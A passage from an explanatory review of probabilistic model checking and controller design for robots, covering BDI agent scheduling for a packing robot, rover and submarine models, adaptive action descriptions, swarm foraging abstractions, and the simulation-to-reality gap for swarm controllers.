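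The same example shows why it helps to consider changing the task as well as the hardware. Suppose the designer adds an instruction to return to the intersection after a missed turn and try again, and the return works with probability 0.8. The probability p that the robot eventually makes the turn is then given by p = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × p, so p = 0.978, and the robot completes a lap with probability p⁴ = 0.916. Halving the failure rate through better steering alone would raise the probability of completing a lap only to 0.95⁴ = 0.815. This comparison assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which was not true of the locked door.

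In the corridor model, by contrast, a wrong turn leads to another of the 34 states, and the policy has a command for that state too. The attempt fails only if the robot enters a region that the task forbids or can no longer reach the destination. But the policy depends on the estimated failure rates. If a worn wheel makes left turns less reliable, the best command in some states may change, and the engineer has to compute a new policy. With Johnson and Kress-Gazit's method, the engineer can keep the controller and its proof and recompute only the probability of success, although that controller may no longer be the best one available.

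## A packing robot that chooses its next task by rule or by chance

The corridor robot had only one task at a time. A robot with several jobs waiting must also decide which one to work on next, and a bad decision can ruin a job even if every motor works perfectly. In 2021, Archibald, Calder and colleagues at the University of Glasgow began to analyse unreliable actions and the choice of task together in *Probabilistic BDI Agents*. Their example is an imaginary factory robot that packs products before they spoil. They used the same robot in two 2023 studies. One settled every choice by a fixed rule or stated probabilities, which produces a Markov chain, and the other left the choices open, which produces an MDP.

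### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The robot's software is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program that keeps three kinds of record. Its beliefs are statements it treats as true, such as "product 1 is packed". Its desires are the events it has to deal with, such as a product waiting on the line. Its intentions are the plans it has started but not finished. The rescue robot that Dennis and colleagues verified also ran a BDI agent.

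A programmer writes the plans in advance. Each plan consists of a triggering event, a condition on the beliefs, and a list of steps. One of the packing robot's plans applies when product 1 needs processing and has at least three time steps left before it spoils. Its steps are to wrap the product in a cheap bag and move it to storage. While running, the agent keeps making three kinds of choice:

- event selection: which waiting event to take up
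- plan selection: which applicable plan to use for that event
- intention selection: which unfinished plan to advance by one step

The agent advances only one plan at a time, but it can switch plans after any step. Definitions of BDI languages usually leave all three choices open, while the software that runs these languages usually follows a fixed order.

The Glasgow team uses a BDI language called CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation). In ordinary CAN, an action has a precondition, a set φ⁻ of beliefs to delete and a set φ⁺ of beliefs to add. If B is the current set of beliefs and the precondition holds, the action changes B to (B \ φ⁻) ∪ φ⁺, so its outcome is certain. Archibald and colleagues replace this single outcome with a list of possible outcomes, whose probabilities pᵢ add up to 1:

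with probability pᵢ, B becomes (B \ φᵢ⁻) ∪ φᵢ⁺.

In the model, moving a product in a cheap bag might add the belief "success" with probability 0.9 and "failure" with probability 0.1. These probabilities represent how the gripper and the bag behave. The robot's program never draws the outcomes at random.

This rule records the outcome of an action only as a change in beliefs, and the model has no separate physical world. The robot therefore learns every outcome immediately and correctly, so the model cannot represent a robot that drops a product without noticing.

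### Two products and two kinds of bag

*Quantitative modelling and analysis of BDI agents* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot with two products, which spoil after 10 and 14 steps of the program unless the robot packs them first. Every step the robot spends on one product brings the other closer to spoiling. The robot can use a cheap bag only while the product has at least three steps left, and it loses the product 10 per cent of the time when moving it in that bag. A premium bag works right up to the deadline and never fails.

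The team measured the deadlines in program steps rather than seconds because the duration of a real step is hard to predict at the design stage. A slow motor or a delayed command therefore can't make a product spoil in this model, although either could in a factory.

The team encodes the program as a bigraph, a diagram of nested and linked parts with rules for rewriting them. The tool BigraphER applies the rules in every possible way and lists the resulting states and transitions, from which PRISM computes the probabilities. In the 2021 study, building the model took about a minute for the fixed orders, which gave 19 to 36 states, and almost five hours for one of the random rules, which gave 697.

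### Six ways to choose the next task

The 2023 Markov-chain study compares six rules for choosing events and intentions. Under most-urgent-first, the robot always works on the product with the nearest deadline. Under first-in-first-out, it works on the product that arrived first, which the team assumes is product 2. Under round-robin, it alternates between the two products at each step. Under the other three rules, it chooses at random, with weights that depend on urgency.

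| Rule | Both succeed | Only product 1 | Only product 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most urgent first | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| First in, first out | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Round-robin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Random, weighted by urgency | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Random, unpacked products first | 0.51 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Random, also counting the steps needed | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

None of the fixed rules ever saves both products. Under most-urgent-first, the robot wraps product 1, carries it to storage and only then turns to product 2, which has spoiled by then. Under round-robin, the robot starts both products early but reaches the bag too late for product 1.

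The simplest random rule gives each product the weight (deadline + progress)⁻³, where "deadline" is the number of steps left and "progress" is the number of steps already spent on that product. A step on product 1 lowers both deadlines by one but adds one only to product 1's progress, so product 1's weight stays the same and product 2's weight rises. The longer the robot neglects a product, the more likely it is to work on that product next. With the starting deadlines, the weights are 10⁻³ and 14⁻³, so the robot picks product 1 with probability 0.73.

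The results exposed a flaw in this formula, which still treats a product as urgent after it is in its bag and can no longer spoil. Archibald and colleagues changed the rule so that the robot never works on a packed product while another is waiting unpacked, and the probability of saving both rose from 0.06 to 0.51. Product 2 now almost always survived, but product 1 spoiled in nearly half the runs. They then subtracted the expected number of packing steps, found by simulating a single product, from each sum. If packing took six steps, for example, the starting weights would become 4⁻³ and 8⁻³, and a draw would pick product 1 with probability 0.89 instead of 0.73. Subtracting the packing time raised the probability of saving both products to 0.97.

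In all these results, the robot takes up new products before it continues old tasks, and clears away finished tasks last. The team also tried choosing among these three operations at random. The best rule then dropped from 0.97 to 0.90, and round-robin lost both products in 80 per cent of runs. (The article's text gives this 0.8 as the probability that both succeed, but its table lists it under both failing.)

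### Whether randomness helps

From these results, Archibald and colleagues conclude that probabilistic selection can reduce the impact of undesirable outcomes compared with ordered or fixed strategies. That holds for the three fixed rules they tried, but the randomness itself doesn't help. When a robot chooses between two options at random, its chance of success is an average of the two options' chances, so it can't exceed the better of the two. For this reason, an MDP with finitely many states always has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as any random one for reaching a goal.

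The MDP study found such a policy for the packing robot, which wraps the more urgent product, then the other, and only then moves both to storage. The best random rule does well because it approximates this order. Each improvement to the weights added information about which product needed attention, and the most-urgent-first rule lacked that information. A fixed rule that ignored packed products would have been a fairer comparison.

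### The choice of bag

Plan selection made much less difference than the order of tasks. The team compared a rule that uses the cheap bag whenever it can with one that gives the cheap bag a weight of 2 and the premium bag 1. Under most-urgent-first, the weighted rule raised product 1's chance of success from 0.90 to 0.93, which is ⅔ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 1. Under the best random rule, it raised the chance of saving both products from 0.97 to 0.98.

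The small effect of plan selection, which Archibald and colleagues call a valuable insight, depends on the options they compared. Both rules favour the cheap bag, which rarely fails. A rule that always chose the premium bag would have raised product 1's chance of being saved from 0.90 to 1. If the cheap bag failed 90 per cent of the time, always using it would save product 1 in only 10 per cent of runs, while the weighted rule would save it in 40 per cent.

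### When action failures matter little

The 2021 study makes a stronger claim, repeated in the 2023 article, that action failures can have only a marginal impact, even when they are very likely, because the agent makes smarter choices about which intention to advance. The evidence comes from raising the cheap bag's failure rate from 10 to 90 per cent. Under most-urgent-first, the probability of saving product 1 fell from over 90 per cent to below 40. Under the best random rule, the probability of saving both products fell by no more than 20 per cent, and under round-robin nothing changed.

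Under the round-robin rule, fewer than three steps remain when the robot chooses a bag for product 2, so the cheap bag is no longer allowed. The robot has to use the premium bag, which never fails, so the cheap bag's failure rate has no effect. Archibald and colleagues give the same explanation for the best random rule, which switches between the products so often that the cheap bag is frequently unavailable.

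A rough calculation supports this. With the weighted choice of bag, the best rule loses product 1 in about 2 per cent of runs when cheap bags fail 10 per cent of the time. If broken cheap bags cause all of those losses, the robot uses a cheap bag in only about 20 per cent of runs. Raising the failure rate to 90 per cent would then cause losses in 18 per cent of runs, which is consistent with the reported drop.

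The robot therefore tolerates an unreliable action mainly by not using it. The weights for choosing an intention don't depend on how often bags fail. The alternative is also more expensive, so the apparent robustness would raise a factory's packaging costs, which the study doesn't include.

The MDP study removes the perfect alternative. Archibald, Calder and colleagues, in *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, let both kinds of bag fail, and let them fail during wrapping as well as moving:

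| | Markov-chain study | MDP study |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapping in a cheap bag fails | 0 | 0.30 |
| Moving a product in a cheap bag fails | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Wrapping in a premium bag fails | 0 | 0.10 |
| Moving a product in a premium bag fails | 0 | 0.10 |
| Product lost in a cheap bag, if packed in time | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Product lost in a premium bag, if packed in time | 0 | 0.19 |

Saving both products in premium bags now requires four successful actions, so the best possible probability is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. If each premium action failed 20 per cent of the time, the best probability would be 0.41, and at 30 per cent it would be 0.24. No choice of task can make up for this, because every route to success includes premium actions. Making the cheap bag worse doesn't change the best probability, because the best policy never uses it. The claim that failures can be marginal is therefore true only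 of actions that the robot can avoid.

The 0.97 from the first study also can't be compared directly with the 0.6561 from the second, because the studies use different failure rates. Under the first study's assumptions, a robot that followed the best order and used only premium bags would presumably succeed every time.

### A range over all choices

With events, plans and intentions all left open, PRISM computed these lowest and highest probabilities:

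| Property | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both products succeed, worst choices | 0 |
| Both products succeed, best choices | 0.6561 |
| Both succeed, with a cheap bag for at least one, best choices | 0.3969 |
| Both succeed, with cheap bags for both, best choices | 0 |

The third figure is 0.7² × 0.9², for one product in each kind of bag. With two cheap bags, the fourth figure would have been 0.7⁴ = 0.24, but no order of steps packs both products in cheap bags before their deadlines.

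A software update might replace the robot's scheduler, the part of the program that chooses the next task. In the Markov-chain study, replacing the best random rule with round-robin would reduce the probability of saving both products from 0.97 to 0. The old figure would no longer apply, and the engineer would have to build and check a new Markov chain. The range from 0 to 0.6561 would still be correct because it covers every scheduler.

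The range covers every possible scheduler, including one that lets both products spoil, so its minimum is 0 and guarantees nothing. The maximum, 0.6561, is more useful to an engineer here. If both products must survive in 90 per cent of cases, no scheduler can achieve it, and each of the four premium actions will have to succeed with probability 0.9^(1/4), or about 0.974. PRISM also produces a policy that reaches the maximum, and a robot that follows this policy exactly has a predicted success probability of 0.6561 rather than a range.

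An engineer can also fix some choices and leave others open. For example, the engineer could program the robot not to move a packed product while another is unpacked, then compute the minimum over the remaining choices. That minimum would hold for every scheduler that obeys the restriction.

The team found one use for random choice, which is to balance the conflicting goals of saving products and spending less on bags. A robot that uses only premium bags saves both products with probability 0.6561, and one that uses a cheap bag for product 1 does so with probability 0.3969. If the robot tosses a fair coin once at the start of each run to choose between these two policies, it saves both products with probability 0.5265 and uses a cheap bag in half the runs. There may be no deterministic policy that offers this compromise. Archibald and colleagues write that it is unclear how to interpret such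 randomised strategies, but over many pairs of products, the strategy seems to mean that half the pairs get the cheaper treatment.

### Assumed failure rates

The range no longer holds if the failure rates change, and all the rates in these studies are assumptions. Nobody measured how often a bag breaks or tested the packing on a physical robot. Lahijanian and colleagues, by contrast, took their corridor robot's probabilities from simulated trials.

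The upper end of the range drops from 0.656 to 0.600 if premium actions fail 12 per cent of the time instead of 10, and rises to 0.716 if they fail 8 per cent of the time. Measuring a 10 per cent failure rate to within two percentage points takes about 860 trials. The multiplication assumes that the four actions fail independently, but a worn gripper would violate that assumption, as the locked door did.

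Archibald and colleagues suggest that results like these could serve as evidence for regulatory certification. A regulator would first need measured failure rates and a check that the deadlines, which are counted in program steps, match the time real products take to spoil. The results depend heavily on these deadlines. With the 2021 study's deadlines of 8 and 12 steps, round-robin lost both products every time, but with two more steps for each product, it always saves product 2.

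The calculations are useful even before any measurements exist, because they showed that three common scheduling rules could never save both products. Better bags would not fix this, since the fault is in the program's logic.

### A rover that fails with perfect wheels

In the MDP study's second example, a rover has to visit two sites, perform an experiment at each and return to base. Every movement succeeds, which separates the scheduling problem from actuation noise, but the lowest probability of completing both visits is still 0.

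The rover fails because it can switch tasks at the wrong moment. It drives to site 1, but before it starts the experiment, the scheduler advances the other task and the rover drives to site 2. The plan for site 1 then fails because the rover is in the wrong place. The agent tries another plan, which takes the rover back to site 1, and the same thing can happen again. CAN discards each failed plan, so after enough interruptions the rover has no plan left for getting to a site, and the mission stops.

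The highest probability of success is 1, so good scheduling avoids the problem entirely. Storm first returned a policy that reached this probability but included needless trips, because the property did not penalise distance. When the team asked for the policy with the least travel, Storm returned the obvious one, in which the rover finishes its work at one site before going to the next.

The model assumes perfect wheels for a technical reason. PRISM and Storm treat the expected cost of reaching a goal as infinite if there is any chance of never reaching it. If the rover had a 1 per cent chance of getting stuck, its expected travel distance would be infinite under every policy, and the tools could not rank the policies by distance. Archibald and colleagues describe a workaround that builds the cost into the property itself, but say that it makes modelling more cumbersome. The limitation is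 awkward for designers of robots with unreliable actuators, who usually care about cost as well as success.

### Beliefs with evidence for and against

In the packing and rover models, every belief is either true or false. *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty* (Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu, 2025) instead represents each belief with two whole numbers, one for the evidence for it and one for the evidence against it. The agent holds the belief if the first number is larger, its opposite if the second is larger, and neither if they are equal. New information adds to one of the two numbers, so a single contrary sensor reading need not overturn a well-supported belief.

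The example is a robotic submarine that has to find a pipeline, survey it and report back. For each stage it chooses one of three depths. Diving deeper improves its chance of finding the pipeline, but surveying at greater depth makes seaweed more likely to disable a thruster. Under the best policy, the submarine scans at the greatest depth, then surveys and reports at the shallowest. Each of these actions has its intended effect with probability 0.9.

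PRISM calculates a maximum success probability of 0.81 for this mission. The maximum probability that the submarine believes it has found the pipe, still has a working thruster and has successfully sent its report is lower, at 0.73. The figures differ because the mission counts as complete once the program has carried out the reporting action, even if the report is lost. Completion therefore requires two uncertain outcomes, each with probability 0.9 (0.9² = 0.81), while the stronger property requires three (0.9³ ≈ 0.73).

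The minimum probability of completion is 0 because of one of the assumed weights. The submarine starts with evidence of 0 for having found the pipe and 3 against. A successful scan at the shallowest depth adds 3 in favour, which only makes the two equal, so the submarine does not believe that it has found the pipe and has no plan for continuing. A policy that scans at this depth therefore always fails, even when the scan works. If the scan added 4 instead of 3, the worst policy would succeed with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the chance of a successful shallow scan followed by a successful deep survey. Designers choose these weights, and unlike failure rates, the weights have no obvious experimental test.

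The team built the method into a tool called CAN-verify, which takes an agent program and some questions in a fixed English wording. Its main limit is the size of the problem it can handle. The time to build the model grew exponentially with the number of areas a surveillance drone had to inspect, from a few seconds to a couple of hours. Once the model was built, checking a property took less than 0.01 seconds.

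### Noticing that an action has changed

All these analyses use action descriptions that stay the same while the robot works. On a long mission, an obstacle may block a route or a joint may wear out, making the description wrong. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020), a later paper that shares some authors with *Practical Verification of Decision-Making*, sets out a design in which the agent detects such changes itself. The agent keeps a description of each of its actions and looks for persistent failures that could indicate hardware degradation, radiation damage or extreme temperatures.

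In *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues built a version of this in Gwendolen, a BDI language. An action description has the form {Pre} A {Post}[n], where Pre lists what must be true before action A, Post lists the changes it should cause, and n is the number of failures the agent tolerates. For a patrol robot, the action move(0, 1) requires the robot to be at waypoint 0 and should leave it at waypoint 1.

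After each action, the agent compares the change in its beliefs with the expected change and writes the result in a log of fixed length. When the number of recent failures of an action reaches that action's threshold, the agent replaces its description with a new one based on the logged failures. It numbers these from oldest to newest, adds up the numbers for each outcome and picks the outcome with the highest total. Suppose the robot tried four times to move from waypoint 0 to waypoint 1, but ended up at waypoint 3 the first two times and stayed at waypoint 0 the last two. The outcomes score 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 4 = 7, so the new description of move(0, 1) is that the robot stays where it is.

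A planner then looks for a sequence of other actions that achieves what the old action did. If move(0, 1) now reliably takes the robot to waypoint 3, the planner can follow it with move(3, 1). Stringer and colleagues tested this in a five-waypoint environment where move(0, 1) always led to waypoint 2. When each optional route was available with probability 0.1, the agent repaired its plan in three runs out of ten. At probabilities of 0.5 and above, it succeeded in nine or ten. With few routes, the repairs could be long, and one lengthened a four-move patrol to six moves. The tests show how often a repair exists when an action fails the same way every time, which is an easier case than an action that fails occasionally.

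The new descriptions contain no probabilities, so the agent can mistake random failures for a change in the action. Suppose the log holds the last five uses of an action that has always failed 30 per cent of the time, like the cheap-bag actions in the MDP study, and the threshold is four failures. The probability of at least four failures in any given five uses is 0.03, so over a long shift the agent would probably reject the description of an action that has not changed. Stringer and colleagues expect the agent to correct such a mistake quickly, because the action's normal results would then count as failures of the new description. But if the repaired plan avoids the action, the agent gets no more results from it and can't discover that it still works, or that someone has cleared the obstacle.

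The method also relies on accurate perception. A robot that misjudges its position will log failures that did not happen, or miss real ones.

Engineers can check a Gwendolen program exhaustively with a tool called AJPF. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends this kind of check before the mission, when speed doesn't matter. But a repaired plan is new code that AJPF has not checked. Stringer and colleagues suggest checking it while the robot is idle, but AJPF is usually very slow, and a robot that needs the new plan at once would have to use it unverified. They also considered verifying the original program in advance against every possible replacement sequence up to a fixed length, but they expect the number of cases to become unwieldy, and programmers would have to add plans for events that can never happen.

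## Robot swarms that make random choices

A robot swarm consists of many simple robots that run the same program and have no leader. Programmers often make these robots switch between behaviours at random. Randomness did not help the packing robot, which made all its decisions alone and with full information, but a swarm robot sees only its own surroundings, and identical robots that see the same thing and follow the same fixed rule will do the same thing.

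Suppose two identical robots face two jobs, one on the left and one on the right, and neither can tell what the other is doing. If the rule is "take the left job", both go left and neither does the job on the right. If each robot tosses a coin to choose, they take different jobs with probability 0.5. A central computer could assign one robot to each job every time, but a swarm has no such computer.

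Random choice also lets a swarm divide its workforce without any communication. If 20 robots are resting in a nest and each leaves with probability 0.1 per second, two leave per second on average, but in about 12 per cent of seconds none leave, and in about 4 per cent five or more do. Each robot's random number generator also needs a different seed, because generators with the same seed would all draw the same sequence.

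### A foraging robot as a state machine

Konur, Dixon and Fisher (2012), in *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking*, used PRISM to study how well robot swarms perform. They had set out their approach in a shorter paper, *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, on robots that search an arena for food and carry it back to a nest. Food adds to the swarm's energy and searching uses it up. Each robot is always in one of five states:

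| State | While time remains | When time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Finds food with probability γf per step and starts grabbing | Homing |
| Grabbing | Gets the food with probability γg and starts depositing; loses it to another robot with probability γl and searches again | Homing |
| Depositing (carrying food home) | Continues | Resting |
| Homing (returning without food) | Continues | Resting |
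| Resting | Continues | Searching |

Konur and colleagues set all five time limits to 50 seconds, γg to 0.8 and γl to 0.1. A robot that has found food therefore has a probability of 0.8/0.9 = 0.889 of getting it. If γf were 0.01, a robot would have a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39 of finding food within its 50 seconds of searching.

The three probabilities in this version describe where the food lies, how well the gripper works and how often other robots interfere, not choices made by the robot's program. An engineer would therefore have to measure them, but Konur and colleagues assumed values.

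A second version adds a random choice that the designer controls. Instead of resting for a fixed time, each resting robot leaves the nest with probability

γs = (λD − H)/N,

where D is the number of robots that have just delivered food, H is the number that have just come home without any, N is the size of the swarm and λ is a setting. With 100 robots, λ = 1.5, ten deliveries and five empty-handed returns, γs is (15 − 5)/100 = 0.1. More robots go out when food is plentiful. (If enough robots return with nothing, the formula gives a negative number, which a program would have to treat as zero.)

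The software uses exactly the probability γs, which anyone can check by reading the code. A model can therefore include γs as an exact number, whereas γf and γg need ranges, as in an interval MDP. The physical world can still affect a programmed choice indirectly, because a robot that miscounts the returning robots will compute the wrong γs even if its random number generator works perfectly.

### Counting robots instead of tracking them

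A model that tracks 100 robots separately has 5¹⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, even without the timers. According to Konur and colleagues, PRISM can analyse models with up to 10¹⁰ states. They therefore use a counting abstraction, which records only how many robots are in each state. There are about 4.6 million ways to divide 100 identical robots among five states. Counting loses no information about the swarm as a whole if the robots are interchangeable.

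Their second simplification does lose information. If 20 robots are searching and each finds food with probability 0.1, the model moves exactly two of them to grabbing, and it rounds any fraction to the nearest whole robot. This removes the chance variation between runs and can badly distort the results for small groups. If four robots are resting and each leaves with probability 0.1 per second, the average number leaving each second is 0.4, which rounds to zero. All four would rest forever in such a model, although real robots would almost certainly all leave within a minute.

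Averages are more accurate for large swarms, but only if the robots' errors are independent. Suppose 100 robots each try to grab an item and succeed independently with probability 0.8. The number of successes has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 4. Now suppose the success rate is 0.9 on a dry floor and 0.7 on a damp one, and the floor is damp half the time. The mean is still 80, but the standard deviation rises to almost 11. With 10,000 robots, the standard deviation from independent errors falls to 0.4 per cent of the swarm, while the variation caused by the floor stays at about 10 per cent. The robots' programmed coin tosses are independent if their seeds differ, but errors in their wheels and grippers may be correlated if the robots share a floor, a supplier or a charging schedule.

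### What the foraging probabilities mean

The swarm starts with 2 million units of energy. Every second, a robot uses 50 units while searching or grabbing, 4 while homing and 2 while resting, and each delivery adds 250. In trial runs with 100 robots, the swarm lost energy when γf was below 0.5 and gained it when γf was above 0.5.

PRISM then checked properties over whole ranges of settings:

| Property | Settings covered | Result |
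|---|---|---|
| Energy stays at or above its starting level from 2,000 to 10,000 seconds | 100 to 500 robots, γf from 0 to 1 | 0.59 |
| Energy never falls to 1.9 million, while γf drops from 1 by 0.1 every 1,000 seconds | 100 to 500 robots | Always true |
| Energy passes 3 million and is above it at the end, with the same decline in food | 100 to 500 robots | 0.31 |
| At least 10 robots are searching at all times after 2,000 seconds, with random resting | 100 to 200 robots, λ from 0 to 1.5 | 0.99 |

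The 0.59 appears to be the share of settings, meaning combinations of the number of robots and γf, for which the swarm's energy stays above its starting level, with every setting weighted equally. It is not the chance that a given swarm will keep its energy up, because the averaged equations give a single outcome once the setting is fixed. This reading fits the trial runs, in which the swarm gained energy for roughly the upper half of the values of γf. A user who knows that food is scarce, with γf around 0.2, should expect the swarm to lose energy.

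The figure of 0.31 has the same problem. The food supply follows a fixed schedule and only the number of robots varies, so the result seems to be the share of swarm sizes for which the swarm ends above 3 million. Large swarms collect more food in total and reach that target more easily. Konur and colleagues describe the figure as the probability that a swarm that exceeds 3 million at some time is also above it at the end, but their formula also counts swarms that never reach 3 million as failures.

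The result for 1.9 million is the most useful of the four because it holds for every swarm size from 100 to 500. However, it guarantees only average behaviour under the assumed probabilities.

### Robots that get in each other's way

The foraging model does not track the robots' positions, so a robot takes 50 seconds to get home from anywhere in the arena, and one in a far corner is as likely to find food as one next to the nest. The model also omits collision avoidance, which Konur and colleagues left for later work, although they tried a version in which grabbing food becomes harder as more robots search.

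Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, added avoidance to a counting model and compared their results with the behaviour of physical robots. Five robots wander at random in a cloakroom 3.7 metres square, pick up platforms called carriers and take them to a deposit area. Searching, picking up and dropping off each have a matching avoidance state. In the simpler of the team's two simulators, the robots were in avoidance states more often than in working ones, so even with only five robots, a model without avoidance would have left out most of what the swarm did.

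The team filled their PRISM models with simulation data. They ran 1,000 trials in the simpler simulator and ten in a detailed one that includes friction and collisions, each lasting 200 seconds. The main safety requirement was that no robot should ever enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and that no more than one should be in the amber zone around it. The robots violated this requirement in both simulators. The team then ran five trials with real robots to test this requirement alone, and the real robots violated it too. An external camera system recorded these average times:

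| | Detailed simulator, 10 trials | Real robots, 5 trials |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The detailed simulator ran the same control code as the robots, so the programmed random choices had the same probabilities in both. Any systematic difference must come from motion, contact or sensing. But Abeywickrama and colleagues do not report how much the trials varied, and five random walks can differ a lot from ten others by chance. The cameras also lost track of robots underneath carriers, once for almost 23 seconds. The direction of the difference is still worrying, because the real robots spent longer in the forbidden places on all three measures.

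Model checking added little to the simulation here. In the PRISM model built from the detailed simulator, a robot was in the red zone in 46 of 200 one-second steps, which matches the simulator's average of 46 seconds. The model built from the simpler simulator gave 14 steps. All the methods indicated that the design was unsafe, which is enough to justify changing it, but the PRISM figures could not be more accurate than the simulators used to build the models.

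### A ranking that reversed on real robots

Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014), in *AutoMoDe*, found that the worse of two controllers can score higher. This matters even to an engineer who only wants to choose the better controller and might otherwise accept inaccurate scores.

They compared two methods that design swarm controllers automatically by trying out candidates in simulation. Their own method, Vanilla, builds a state machine with at most four states from ready-made parts. The parts are six behaviours, such as exploring, stopping and moving towards a light, and six conditions for switching between them, such as "the floor is black". One condition triggers a switch with a fixed probability, so the method can build random choices into the robot.

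The other method, EvoStick, produces a neural network that uses adjustable weights to convert sensor readings into speeds for the two wheels. EvoStick starts with 100 networks and tests each ten times. It keeps the best 20, replaces the other 80 with randomly altered copies of the best 20, and repeats the process.

The two methods, EvoStick and Vanilla, designed controllers for 20 e-pucks, two-wheeled robots seven centimetres across. In one task the robots had to gather on one of two black areas, and in the other they had to forage. EvoStick's controllers scored higher in simulation, but Vanilla's scored higher on the real robots.

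The two methods also used different search algorithms, which could have explained Vanilla's advantage on hardware. Francesca and colleagues tested this by combining EvoStick's type of network with Vanilla's search algorithm. This combination never did better than EvoStick, so the advantage did not come from a stronger search.

*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with nine methods that evolve neural networks and with Chocolate, an improved version of Vanilla. Each method designed ten controllers for each of five tasks. In simulation, the evolved networks performed about as well as Chocolate's state machines and sometimes better. On 20 real e-pucks, the networks did significantly worse than the state machines and only slightly better than robots wandering at random. The small differences between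 the nine methods in simulation disappeared on the real robots.

Videos of the runs suggested physical causes. Real robots got stuck against walls and each other, while simulated ones slipped past, so Hasselmann and colleagues suspect that the simulator models friction poorly. Some real robots also followed squashed, irregular paths instead of the orderly circles seen in simulation, probably because their motors and sensors differed slightly. Both problems grew worse where robots crowded together. Clustering against walls might also help explain the cloakroom results, since the fire exit there is in a corner.

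The wandering robots drive straight until they meet an obstacle, turn for a random time and drive on. They performed about the same in simulation and reality, which Hasselmann and colleagues take as evidence that the simulator is reasonably accurate. This is a weak test, because a small error in a randomly chosen heading just produces another random heading. The same error could disrupt a controller much more if it relies on 20 robots circling in step.

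### Testing under a second noise model

Researchers usually explain such failures by saying that reality is more complicated than simulation. Ligot and Birattari, in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap* (2020), tested this explanation without using any real robots. They let the methods design controllers in one simulation model and then ran the controllers in another that differed only in its noise levels. In a later article, *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (2022), they list the settings:

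| Noise | Design model | Second model | Range for random models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed (standard deviation) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Light sensor (largest error) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 to 1.50 |
| Chance of failing to locate a neighbour | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.00 |

The simulator adds a new random error to each wheel's speed ten times a second. The other two sensors, which detect obstacles and floor colour, have the same noise in both fixed models.

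EvoStick's foraging score was significantly lower in the second model (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷), though the p-value does not measure the size of the drop. The experiment also reproduced the reversal seen on hardware, but this alone is weak evidence because Ligot and Birattari had searched by trial and error for noise levels that would produce it. They therefore repeated the test with models drawn at random from the ranges in the table, and the results held. They conclude that performance can fall even when the new environment is no more complex than the one used for design. In their view, the design methods overfit by exploiting details of one simulator that are absent elsewhere.

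Wheel noise tripled between the two fixed models, but the experiment cannot show how much of the fall it caused, because the largest light-sensor error grew 18-fold at the same time and the foraging robots use a light to find the nest. The wheel errors in both models also average zero, so the models leave out the constant differences between robots that Hasselmann and colleagues suspected.

In the 2022 article, Ligot and Birattari tested whether the second model could predict real performance. They collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, all designed in the first model and tested on e-pucks, and ran them in both models. They measured the error of each prediction as

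((predicted score − real score)/real score)².

The median error was 1.0 for the design model and 0.26 for the second model. The square roots of these errors give the size of a typical miss, which was 100 per cent of the real score in the design model and about 51 per cent in the second. Almost all of the improvement came from evolved networks, whose median error fell from nearly 26 to 1. An error of 26 means a predicted score about six times the real one, while an error of 1 means a prediction of either twice the real score or zero. These medians suggest, very roughly, that the predicted scores of evolved networks were at least two thirds lower in the second model. For state machines, the median error was about 0.1 in both models.

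Predicting which of two controllers would do better on real robots was harder. Over 43,520 pairs, the design model's predictions were correct 47 per cent of the time and the second model's 54 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for random guessing. When the two controllers came from different families of design method, the figures were 51 and 67 per cent. Most controllers had only one run on real robots, so some of the apparent mistakes were probably due to luck in that run.

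If the second model predicts reality better, designing controllers in it might seem the obvious next step. Ligot and Birattari tried this with 80 new controllers on 20 e-pucks and measured how much of the simulated score disappeared on hardware:

| Method | Designed in the first model | Designed in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate (state machines) | 29% | 25% |
| EvoStick (neural networks) | 81% | 86% |

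Changing the model made no clear difference to either method. The second model had better predicted the performance of controllers designed without it, but when EvoStick used it to design controllers, it overestimated their real performance about as much as the first model had. An engineer who wants a second noise model as a check therefore has to keep it out of the design process.

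## A drone in turbulence, with noise known only from samples

Ligot and Birattari chose the noise levels in their simulators themselves. An engineer can instead work from recorded samples of the noise. Badings, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, applied this approach to a simulated delivery drone in turbulence. Turbulence counts as actuation noise here because it makes the executed motion differ from the commanded one, even if the motors work perfectly. The 2021 method uses noise samples to compute a range for each transition probability, then computes a controller with a guaranteed chance of reaching the target. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, extended the guarantee from single transitions to the whole controller.

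### Dividing flight into regions

The drone's state consists of its position and velocity along three axes. Along one axis, with position p, velocity v and a commanded acceleration u between −4 and 4, one time step produces:

- new position: p + v + 0.5u + noise
- new velocity: v + u + noise

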